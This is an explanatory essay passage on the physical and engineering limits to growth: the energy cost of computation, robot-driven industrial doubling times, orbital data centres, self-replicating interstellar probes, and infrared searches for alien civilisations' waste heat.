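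Waste heat sets a firm limit on growth on a planet that people want to live on, but machines in space can radiate heat from a much larger area. Balbi and Lingam see three possible paths for a technological species: it can keep growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable, stop growing, or move its industry off the planet. Waste heat therefore gives a fast-growing civilisation a reason to build in space, and it does not count against a forecast that already includes building there.

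### The energy cost of a calculation

Computing has its own energy limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. Erasing one bit of information gives off at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why the cost is unavoidable. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

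Chips also need a safety margin so that this random motion doesn't flip their bits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch. The best transistors now use 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about a hundred times the practical minimum and more than ten thousand times Landauer's limit.

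A whole AI system is much further from the limit than a single transistor. One multiplication takes thousands of switches, and the system also has to move the data, so it uses 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ joules per operation. Mamaluy and colleagues think that circuits which multiply with a few electric charges could cut this by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Such circuits would need purpose-built transistors and wiring.

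The ceiling is lower for conventional chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. At that pace, chips would reach the limit around 2044.

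This ceiling rules out Kurzweil's hardware forecast for the mid-2040s, unless chips change fundamentally. He expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then. At the ceiling, a computer that fast would need 21 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. His figure for one year's spending is a trillion dollars, and the computers that would buy would need over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The comparison treats each of his calculations as a four-bit operation, which is reasonable because four bits is close to some estimates of the brain's precision.

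### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasure. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information and must give off heat. A Toffoli gate passes the first two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum on the heat it gives off.

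Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that reversible steps of this kind can perform any computation. Lloyd compares the energy to a loan that the computer takes from a battery, uses for a step and then returns. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones.

Reversible chips would still produce some heat, because a computer has to correct its errors and erase the faulty bits. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, add that any thinking system with a finite memory must eventually erase old memories to make room for new ones. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because these would require a substantial redesign. The 200-fold ceiling therefore limits only one technology, as Kurzweil would expect, but his forecast needs a successor technology that nobody has yet built at a useful scale.

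### The largest possible computers

Lloyd also calculated a speed limit for computers of any design. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E ÷ (πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could devote all the energy in its mass to calculation, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a hypothetical one-kilogram computer running at the limits set by physics, would be impractical. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's total output.

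Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is a hundred trillion times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined, though Lloyd's operations are simpler than Kurzweil's calculations. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. Only an almost perfectly reversible computer could come near the limit, so the limit is not evidence that engineers can reach it.

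For the universe as a whole, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much information a civilisation could ever process in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede faster than light and become permanently unreachable. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines can return energy only from matter within half the distance to the cosmic horizon, and the expansion weakens the beams on the way. In this scenario, the civilisation collects about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

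An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, so processing a bit at the central computer takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. From this limit, Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years for any civilisation.

Their figure is easy to reproduce. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers had performed 10³¹ operations in the previous two years. Reaching 10¹²⁰ from there takes 296 doublings, or about 590 years at one doubling every two years. Kurzweil's curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, would reach it by the 2130s.

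This limit depends on the acceleration continuing, and physicists have disputed whether it applies to every kind of thinking. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could last forever on finite energy by hibernating for ever longer periods. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Krauss and Starkman argued that this was impossible, and Dyson replied that the core of his idea survives if the computers are analogue instead of digital. The dispute has no bearing on whether AI could become superintelligent this century.

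### Growth without more energy

An economy can grow without using more energy if it uses energy more efficiently or produces more services and fewer goods. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long-standing dispute on this point. One side, mostly natural scientists, stresses that resources are finite, and the other, mostly economists, replies that higher productivity and substitutes can make those resources go further.

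Murphy accepts that the economy has grown faster than energy use. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year, with about 2 points coming from growth in energy use and 1 point from falling energy use per dollar. But the room for further efficiency gains is limited, since electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If energy and materials stopped growing while the economy grew tenfold a century, physical goods would fall from half of all spending to 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Murphy finds it absurd that food and energy, which are essential and would be in fixed supply, could become almost free, since one rich person could buy them all and raise the price.

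His argument is convincing over many centuries but weak over a single century. In rich countries, farming has already fallen from most of the economy to a few per cent of it, although food supplies grew. Computing also has far more room for efficiency gains than motors or lamps. Besides the possible gains in chips, Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI software could improve about a trillionfold. An AI system could therefore become much more capable without a larger power supply.

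Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applies the limits to economic value in *This Can't Go On*. He calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Some readers objected that people might value their experiences ever more highly without using more matter. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would reach even that level in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he overcounts the seconds in a year by a factor of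 ten. He admits this is not a proof, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a few centuries old to last that long.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers people who asked why a limit thousands of years away matters by arguing that this is a short time compared with the history of the species or its possible future. Steady growth of a few per cent a year therefore looks like a brief and unusual period, which could end in stagnation, collapse or explosive growth. He calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

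### How much room is left

Becker and Karnofsky agree that present growth must end. Becker dismisses Kurzweil's forecast for this reason, while Karnofsky concludes that we should prepare for something strange, possibly including explosive growth driven by AI. The physics is compatible with Karnofsky's conclusion, because the limits are far enough away to allow enormous growth first.

| Limit | Room for growth | Doublings | What could ease it |
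|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 6 degrees from waste heat | 500-fold | 9 | sunshades, or industry in space |
| Efficiency of conventional chips | 200-fold from 2023 | 8 | analogue or reversible circuits |
| All the Sun's light | 2 × 10¹³-fold | 44 | other stars, but only as fast as ships can reach them |
| Total computation in the reachable universe | 10⁸⁹ times two years' computing around 2002 | 296 | nothing known, if cosmic acceleration continues |

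Even the nearest of these limits would not prevent superintelligence. A conventional chip at the efficiency limit calculated by Ho and colleagues could perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, on about 4 watts. The world's present energy supply could power nearly five trillion such chips, more than 500 for every living person.

Becker thinks Kurzweil's estimate could be far too low. He cites a 2008 study, co-written by Nick Bostrom, that allows for about 10²⁶ calculations per second. At that rate, simulating a single brain on the same chips would take 21 gigawatts. But that is the power needed to copy a brain in great detail, which today's AI systems do not attempt. A real brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible at that power.

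Kurzweil accepts that nearby matter and energy will eventually constrain growth, but he mistakenly treats expansion through space as a way to continue the same trend. The speed of light prevents the trend from continuing that way. It would still allow several decades of explosive growth around one star, followed by a much slower spread to others.

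## Engineering estimates for robot industry and interstellar expansion

Explosive growth around the Sun would require machines that can build more machines without human help. Until such machines exist, a superintelligence would depend on people to run its mines, power stations and factories. After that, the speed of physical growth would depend on how quickly an automated industry could copy itself.

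### From supervised workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect such an industry to develop in three stages. At first, people do the physical work while AI systems watch them through cameras and tell them how to do it better. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, production shifts to nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build things almost atom by atom.

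They estimate that AI supervision could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to ten. But the factors overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they hire good workers. Producing ten times as much would also require far more steel and electricity, which better instructions and management can't supply on their own.

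To estimate how fast robot factories could multiply, they divide the value of American manufacturers' physical capital by the value it produced in 2022:

doubling time = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years

This leaves out labour, which makes up roughly half of production costs. But robots could work day and night, and superhuman management might make the same machines two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar settle on about one year.

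As a check, they estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at the pace of a very good worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. However, today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because a factory can spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, half of the factories would be less than a year old, and the robots would have to pay for them almost at once. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, but cheap AI engineers would lower it to about one.

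### Doubling times from industrial records

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that no other technology improves.

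The method is easiest to see in an economy with a single industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of equipment and requires k dollars of equipment in total. If the economy reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.7 (all invented values), 40 cents of each dollar is available for new equipment. The economy then grows at a continuous rate, g, of 0.57 a year and doubles in 0.69 ÷ g, or 1.2 years. With 400 industries, we also have to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. John von Neumann worked out how to do this in the 1930s.

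Binder gives the details in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds costs. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

| Costs included | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
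| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays before new equipment and buildings are ready | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Replacing workers with robots costs little in this model. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because it must also build steelworks, power stations and machine shops. The article plays down the effect of more expensive robots and chips, but Binder's technical tables show that if both the price of a robot and the computing needed per worker were ten times higher, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. His estimate of the computing needed per worker could be off by far more than a factor of ten.

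### What could slow it down

Shortages of metal have little effect on total costs. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and halving the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. If the economy grew fivefold, copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost add little to the total.

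Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough equipment for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. If factories run around the clock, and not counting delays, switching to solar panels and batteries lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, while switching to nuclear power lengthens it to 1.4 years.

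Construction time matters about as much. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If buildings tie up materials for two years before they become useful, the doubling time also rises to 1.4 years. Such delays slow a fast-growing economy more, because the same materials could otherwise have doubled in that time.

The model does not include regulation, which Binder expects to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be richer and better armed than its neighbours. This is reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, though countries that make chips and machine tools could delay everyone else for a long time. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder expects displaced workers to move to any tasks that machines can't do. If one task in twenty were left to people, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran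 short.

These doubling times apply only after the mix of goods that industry produces has changed. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, but 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that energy production would take about four to five years to double after full automation. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

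*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates growth in robot production from the supply of parts. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision gears that let small motors move heavy limbs. The world makes about three million of one type each year, and a humanoid needs six, so production can't exceed about 500,000 robots a year until suppliers expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the expansion. If robots helped build factories, production could exceed them after the first few years.

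Binder's result is good evidence that existing industrial methods would allow yearly doubling if machines could replace all the workers, but it doesn't show that anyone would organise an economy this way. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether consumers could afford so much output. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's production, which provides a use for three or four doublings. Building on the scale of the solar system would take dozens more, and would happen only if someone wanted the result.

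### How fast could it become?

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as robots get cheaper to make. Across the whole economy, costs have tended to halve after about three doublings of production. If robots follow this pattern, their growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which gives an exponent r of 4/3 in the growth equation. If the first doubling took a year, the number of robots in the equation would become infinite in just under five years, though physical limits would prevent this in practice.

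Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate those limits. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they consider days or weeks a reasonable limit on how quickly advanced machines could double. They also calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, over 10,000 for every living person. But a fruit fly has an easier task than a factory, because it only has to make more flies and it starts from ripe fruit, in which another organism has already done most of the chemistry.

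A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong objected that solar-powered factories can't double faster than their panels repay the energy used to make them, which takes about a year for today's panels. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces today's panels with flimsy ones that last one year instead of 25. With storage and long power lines, his system repays the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he allows for factories and production delays, his designs could double in roughly 9 to 23 days. They rely on a type of solar cell nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy does.

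### A million data centres in orbit

Musk's proposal for a million satellites that would serve as data centres is the most ambitious current plan to move industry into space. He merged SpaceX with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*). Universe Today reports his claim that the satellites would be the cheapest source of AI computing within two to three years.

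Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space-based data centers* describes how the plan would grow. Each tonne of satellite would supply 100 kilowatts of computing, and hourly launches would add 100 gigawatts a year. Launches from Earth might eventually add a terawatt a year. Factories on the Moon would then make the satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher would send them into deep space. Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026) quotes Musk's figure of 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, which he says would fund a civilisation on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the universe".

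Adding 100 gigawatts a year would require launching a million tonnes a year, or 114 tonnes every hour. The whole world launched roughly two thousand tonnes in 2024. When Scientific American covered the merger, SpaceX had barely begun to show that Starship, the giant rocket it is developing for such loads, could launch satellites.

Launch prices would also have to fall a long way. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one watt of computing for five years on Earth costs about $3.50. At 100 watts per kilogram, free sunlight would save about $350 for each kilogram in orbit, but customers of SpaceX's Falcon rockets pay several times that for launch. Computing in orbit would also avoid the cost of land and long waits for a power connection, but it would add the cost of radiators and protection from radiation.

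Cooling a satellite is harder than the low temperature of space suggests, because a vacuum insulates, as in a thermos flask, and the satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, writes that the satellites need no cooling water because space is so cold, but they would need large radiators. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 830 watts per square metre from its two faces, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would need at least 120 square metres of radiator and about 300 square metres of solar panel. Engineers could build that, but keeping the whole satellite to one tonne would be difficult. A current Nvidia rack that draws about 120 kilowatts weighs well over a tonne, although much of that is metal that a purpose-built design could leave out.

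Musk also expects almost no maintenance costs, but nobody would repair most of the satellites, so SpaceX would have to replace them. If they lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would mean launching about 550 a day. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts a year, the fleet would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, because launches after the fifth year would only replace old satellites.

The plan for a million satellites received its main regulatory approval on 25 November 2026 from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American satellites' use of radio frequencies. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, as Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, a tenth by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It could launch them sooner,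 but the first deadline is far later than Musk's two to three years. The FCC dismissed objections about astronomy and the atmosphere as outside its jurisdiction. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that technical feasibility and crowded orbits remain open questions. An observer quoted by Cosmic Log suspected that Musk chose the figure of a million for publicity before selling SpaceX shares.

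At 100 kilowatts per tonne, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year in the lunar stage would require 5 to 10 billion tonnes of satellites annually, several times the weight of all the steel the world makes in a year. Only factories that build more factories could reach that scale on the Moon, where no one has yet built a factory. Musk says the lunar stage would capture a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power, but at a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1 per cent would take nearly four billion years. If lunar output doubled every year instead, it would take about 32 years. Musk's plan thus depends on the same self-copying industry as Binder's.

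### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the most detailed case that such an industry could spread across the universe. Armstrong also organised the outside audit of Kurzweil's predictions that year. The two call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what future engineers might plausibly build within known physics.

The first step towards interstellar expansion in "Eternity in Six Hours" is a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The paper proposes building it from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. If half of the planet became mirrors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, each square metre of mirror could weigh 3.9 kilograms. A solid iron sheet of that weight would be half a millimetre thick, and a thin film on struts would need much less material.

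Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, so the first square kilometre of panels can lift about 33 kilograms a second, or five million tonnes in five years. Half of this material becomes about 670 square kilometres of mirrors.

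Those collectors then power the next round, which again multiplies the area about 670-fold. Surrounding the Sun takes six rounds, or 30 years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful simulation, it takes 31 years, and most of the planet is used up in the last four.

The calculation includes energy and a delay, but not the limits that the supply of excavators, refineries and robots would place on growth. An area that grows 670-fold in five years doubles about every six months, twice as fast as Binder's estimate for industry on Earth. The swarm needs 55 doublings, which would take 55 years at one doubling a year and 275 years at one every five years. These differences are tiny compared with the history of a galaxy but large for a forecast about this century or the next.

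### A 30-gram seed

The swarm would power the launch of self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials at their destination. Each probe would carry a replicator to make the copies and whatever the probe needs to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms. They find it encouraging that an acorn can weigh a gram and grow into a large structure that makes more acorns. Storing information would add little weight, since DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits per gram, close to half of all the data in the world when they wrote.

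Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of the replicator in a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so they wouldn't carry fuel for departure. They would need fuel to stop. For a rocket that brakes from speed v, the required mass is

launch mass ÷ replicator mass = e^(artanh(v ÷ c) ÷ u)

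where c is the speed of light and u is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg use 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. Because the relationship is exponential, a fission probe that weighs 31 tonnes at half the speed of light would weigh 32 million tonnes at 80 per cent. Each fuel therefore suits a different speed.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
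|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion design. Sending two probes to each galaxy takes 1.5 billion probes, and each needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If the launchers lose half of their energy and the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light, it collects enough energy to launch them all in six hours. The probes would travel for up to billions of years. Only those sent to the most distant galaxies could work without a rocket, because the expansion of the universe would take away most of their speed on the way.

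The six-hour figure measures the energy needed for the launches, not the time they would take. Launching 1.5 billion probes in six hours would mean 70,000 launches a second. Each launch would take as much energy as the world now uses in nearly three years. Even if the probe could withstand 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a gun would need a barrel about 60 million kilometres long to reach 80 per cent of light speed, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could push the probe without a barrel, and Armstrong and Sandberg list both as alternatives.

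One proposal is to send a probe directly to every galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next. On arrival, each probe would build a new swarm and launch probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of copies could reach nearly every star within range.

### Dust

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive one grenade and no more. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then

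R = e^(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the longest trips R is about 31, and they allow 40. If dust were ten times as common, R would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or nearly 10¹⁵ probes per galaxy. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. Rocket efficiency is just as sensitive, since halving that of the fission rocket raises its launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,500.

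The dust calculation also assumes the probe folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is reasonable for a one-kilogram probe, but a 15-tonne fusion probe as dense as water would have to be 150 kilometres long to fit. A more compact one would need a good shield. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending a light screen ahead to break up the grains, with a magnetic field to deflect the fragments, but they don't include this shielding in their numbers.

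Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so launching directly from the Sun may not work. If so, the first probes would have to build staging posts thousands of light-years away, outside the Milky Way. This would add little to a journey of billions of years, but it would put the main launch thousands of years in the future, however quickly machines take Mercury apart.

### The reachable universe

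Probes can't reach every galaxy that telescopes can see, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The greatest distance that light leaving today can ever cover, measured on a map of where galaxies are now, is

distance = ∫ c dt ÷ a(t)

where a(t) is how much the universe has stretched since today. In the far future, a(t) will double about every 12 billion years. Light will therefore cover half as much of today's map in each period as in the one before, and even an endless journey adds up to a finite distance, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

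In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It extends about 16.5 billion light-years from Earth and contains some 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of the observable universe. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed can reach galaxies now up to 13 billion light-years away, but those launched at 50 per cent can reach only galaxies within 4 billion light-years.

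The limit also moves inwards by one light-year every year, which puts three or four more galaxies permanently out of reach. This yearly loss is only one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, so a civilisation that waited a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of them.

### What exists and what is assumed

| Component | Present state | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power in space | in routine use | about 10²⁶ watts |
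| Compact data storage | laboratory tests with DNA | a few grams that last for billions of years |
| Electromagnetic launchers | test guns reach a few kilometres a second | at least 150,000 kilometres a second |
| Fission rocket | small reactors have flown in space | one that releases 90% of the energy in its uranium |
| Fusion rocket | none | one light enough for a 15-tonne probe |
| Automated mining and manufacturing | many automated steps, with human staff | a complete industry with no people |
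| Self-replicating probe | none, though living things copy themselves | 30 grams, able to start an industry from bare rock |

The self-replicating probe is by far the largest assumption. An acorn makes wood and grows in soil, air and rain, whereas a replicator on an asteroid would have to refine metals, make computer chips and solar cells, and eventually build launchers, starting with tools that weigh less than a letter. Forethought expects that even on Earth, self-replication will take a large network of factories rather than a single robot. Engineers know of molecular designs far lighter than 30 grams, but Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that no one knows how to build them.

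Sceptics can also point to the length of the journey. No machine has worked for even a thousand years without repair, and a probe to a distant galaxy would have to switch back on after billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that there may be unknown limits on what machines can automate, on how fast large objects can travel or on how long they can last. They argue against such limits starting from the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and that they can automate any task they can do, but neither assumption is a law of physics.

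They answer most practical objections by arguing that the plan has enormous room for error. The energy needed rises in proportion to the replicator's mass, so using the 500-tonne version raises the time needed to collect it from six hours to 11,400 years. A million-tonne replicator would take about 23 million years, still a small fraction of the travel time. A civilisation that survived for a million years could spend nearly all its energy on other things and still launch the lighter probes. This is a strong answer to the objection that intergalactic travel would need too much energy, but it doesn't help if no replicator of any size can do the job.

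### Why a possible design doesn't give a date

Armstrong and Sandberg call their design robust because most of its parts have alternatives. Alternatives do improve the odds. If a project has six necessary parts, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the whole project has a 12 per cent chance. If every part has two independent options with that chance, the figure rises to 57 per cent. But the options may share a weakness. All the launch methods in the paper, for example, need the Dyson swarm, which needs automated factories. Nobody has measured any of these chances, and a proof that a machine breaks no physical law shows only that its chance of working is above zero.

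Predicting a date is harder still, because the calculations leave out when the work would begin. The 31-year estimate for Mercury assumes that an automated mine and factory are already running there. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that self-replicating machines and AI will become available "over the next few millennia", which is enough for their argument but doesn't support Kurzweil's timeline of a couple of centuries. Freitas's probe has looked feasible on paper since 1980, but nobody has started to build one.

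A superintelligence might design a working self-replicating probe much sooner than people could, but it would still have to test the probe, and greater intelligence can't speed up some tests. At half the speed of light, a trial flight to the nearest star would take more than eight years, and a signal confirming its arrival would take another four to reach Earth.

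## What the apparent absence of expanding civilisations implies

Humanity would need many years to test a single interstellar probe, but older civilisations could have launched theirs long ago. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum put the time a civilisation would need to spread through the Milky Way at 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so even the slowest of these expansions could have finished a hundred times over, yet nobody has found a sign of one.

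Fermi's question becomes harder to answer if probes can also cross between galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg's feasibility study suggests. A probe that left a billion years ago at half the speed of light could have travelled about 500 million light-years. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, about half a million lie within that distance. For a probe that left five billion years ago at nearly the speed of light, the number is more than half a billion. Such early starts seem possible because most Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, often by billions of years, as Armstrong points out in Oxford University's *Silence in the sky*. Sandberg adds that if advanced civilisations exist and all stay at home, every one of them across billions of galaxies must have made that choice.

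### Searching galaxies for waste heat

Astronomers can look for expansion without waiting for visitors. Freeman Dyson argued in 1960 that the waste heat of a civilisation which collects much of its star's light should be visible in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) applies this to whole galaxies with a simple balance:

starlight absorbed + energy from other sources = waste heat + energy sent out in other forms

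If a civilisation absorbed 30 per cent of its galaxy's starlight and turned it all into heat, the galaxy would lose 30 per cent of its visible light and gain the same amount of infrared. Unfortunately, interstellar dust has much the same effect.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) uses NASA's WISE infrared telescope. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies, compared with 163 in the only earlier search of this kind. No galaxy turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, though these are probably dusty galaxies forming stars quickly. The limits are cautious because they include almost all of a galaxy's infrared glow as possible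 waste heat from machines.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, got a stricter limit from 19,617 nearby galaxies. If a fraction f of all galaxies has a detectable civilisation, the chance of finding none in N galaxies is about e^(−f × N). This falls to 5 per cent when f × N is 3, so a search that finds nothing in 19,617 galaxies limits f to about 1 in 6,500. That limit is for civilisations that give off very large amounts of waste heat, but it is nearly as strict for one that uses a fifth of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. The light from a typical galaxy in the sample is less than 300 million years old, so we see these galaxies as they were fairly recently.

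However, Huang and colleagues first removed galaxies whose colours suggested rapid star formation or a black hole swallowing gas. Large amounts of waste heat would produce similar colours, so this step could have discarded the galaxies they were looking for. They answer that skipping it hardly changes their limits, but that shows only that the sample size hardly changes, not that the discarded galaxies are natural.

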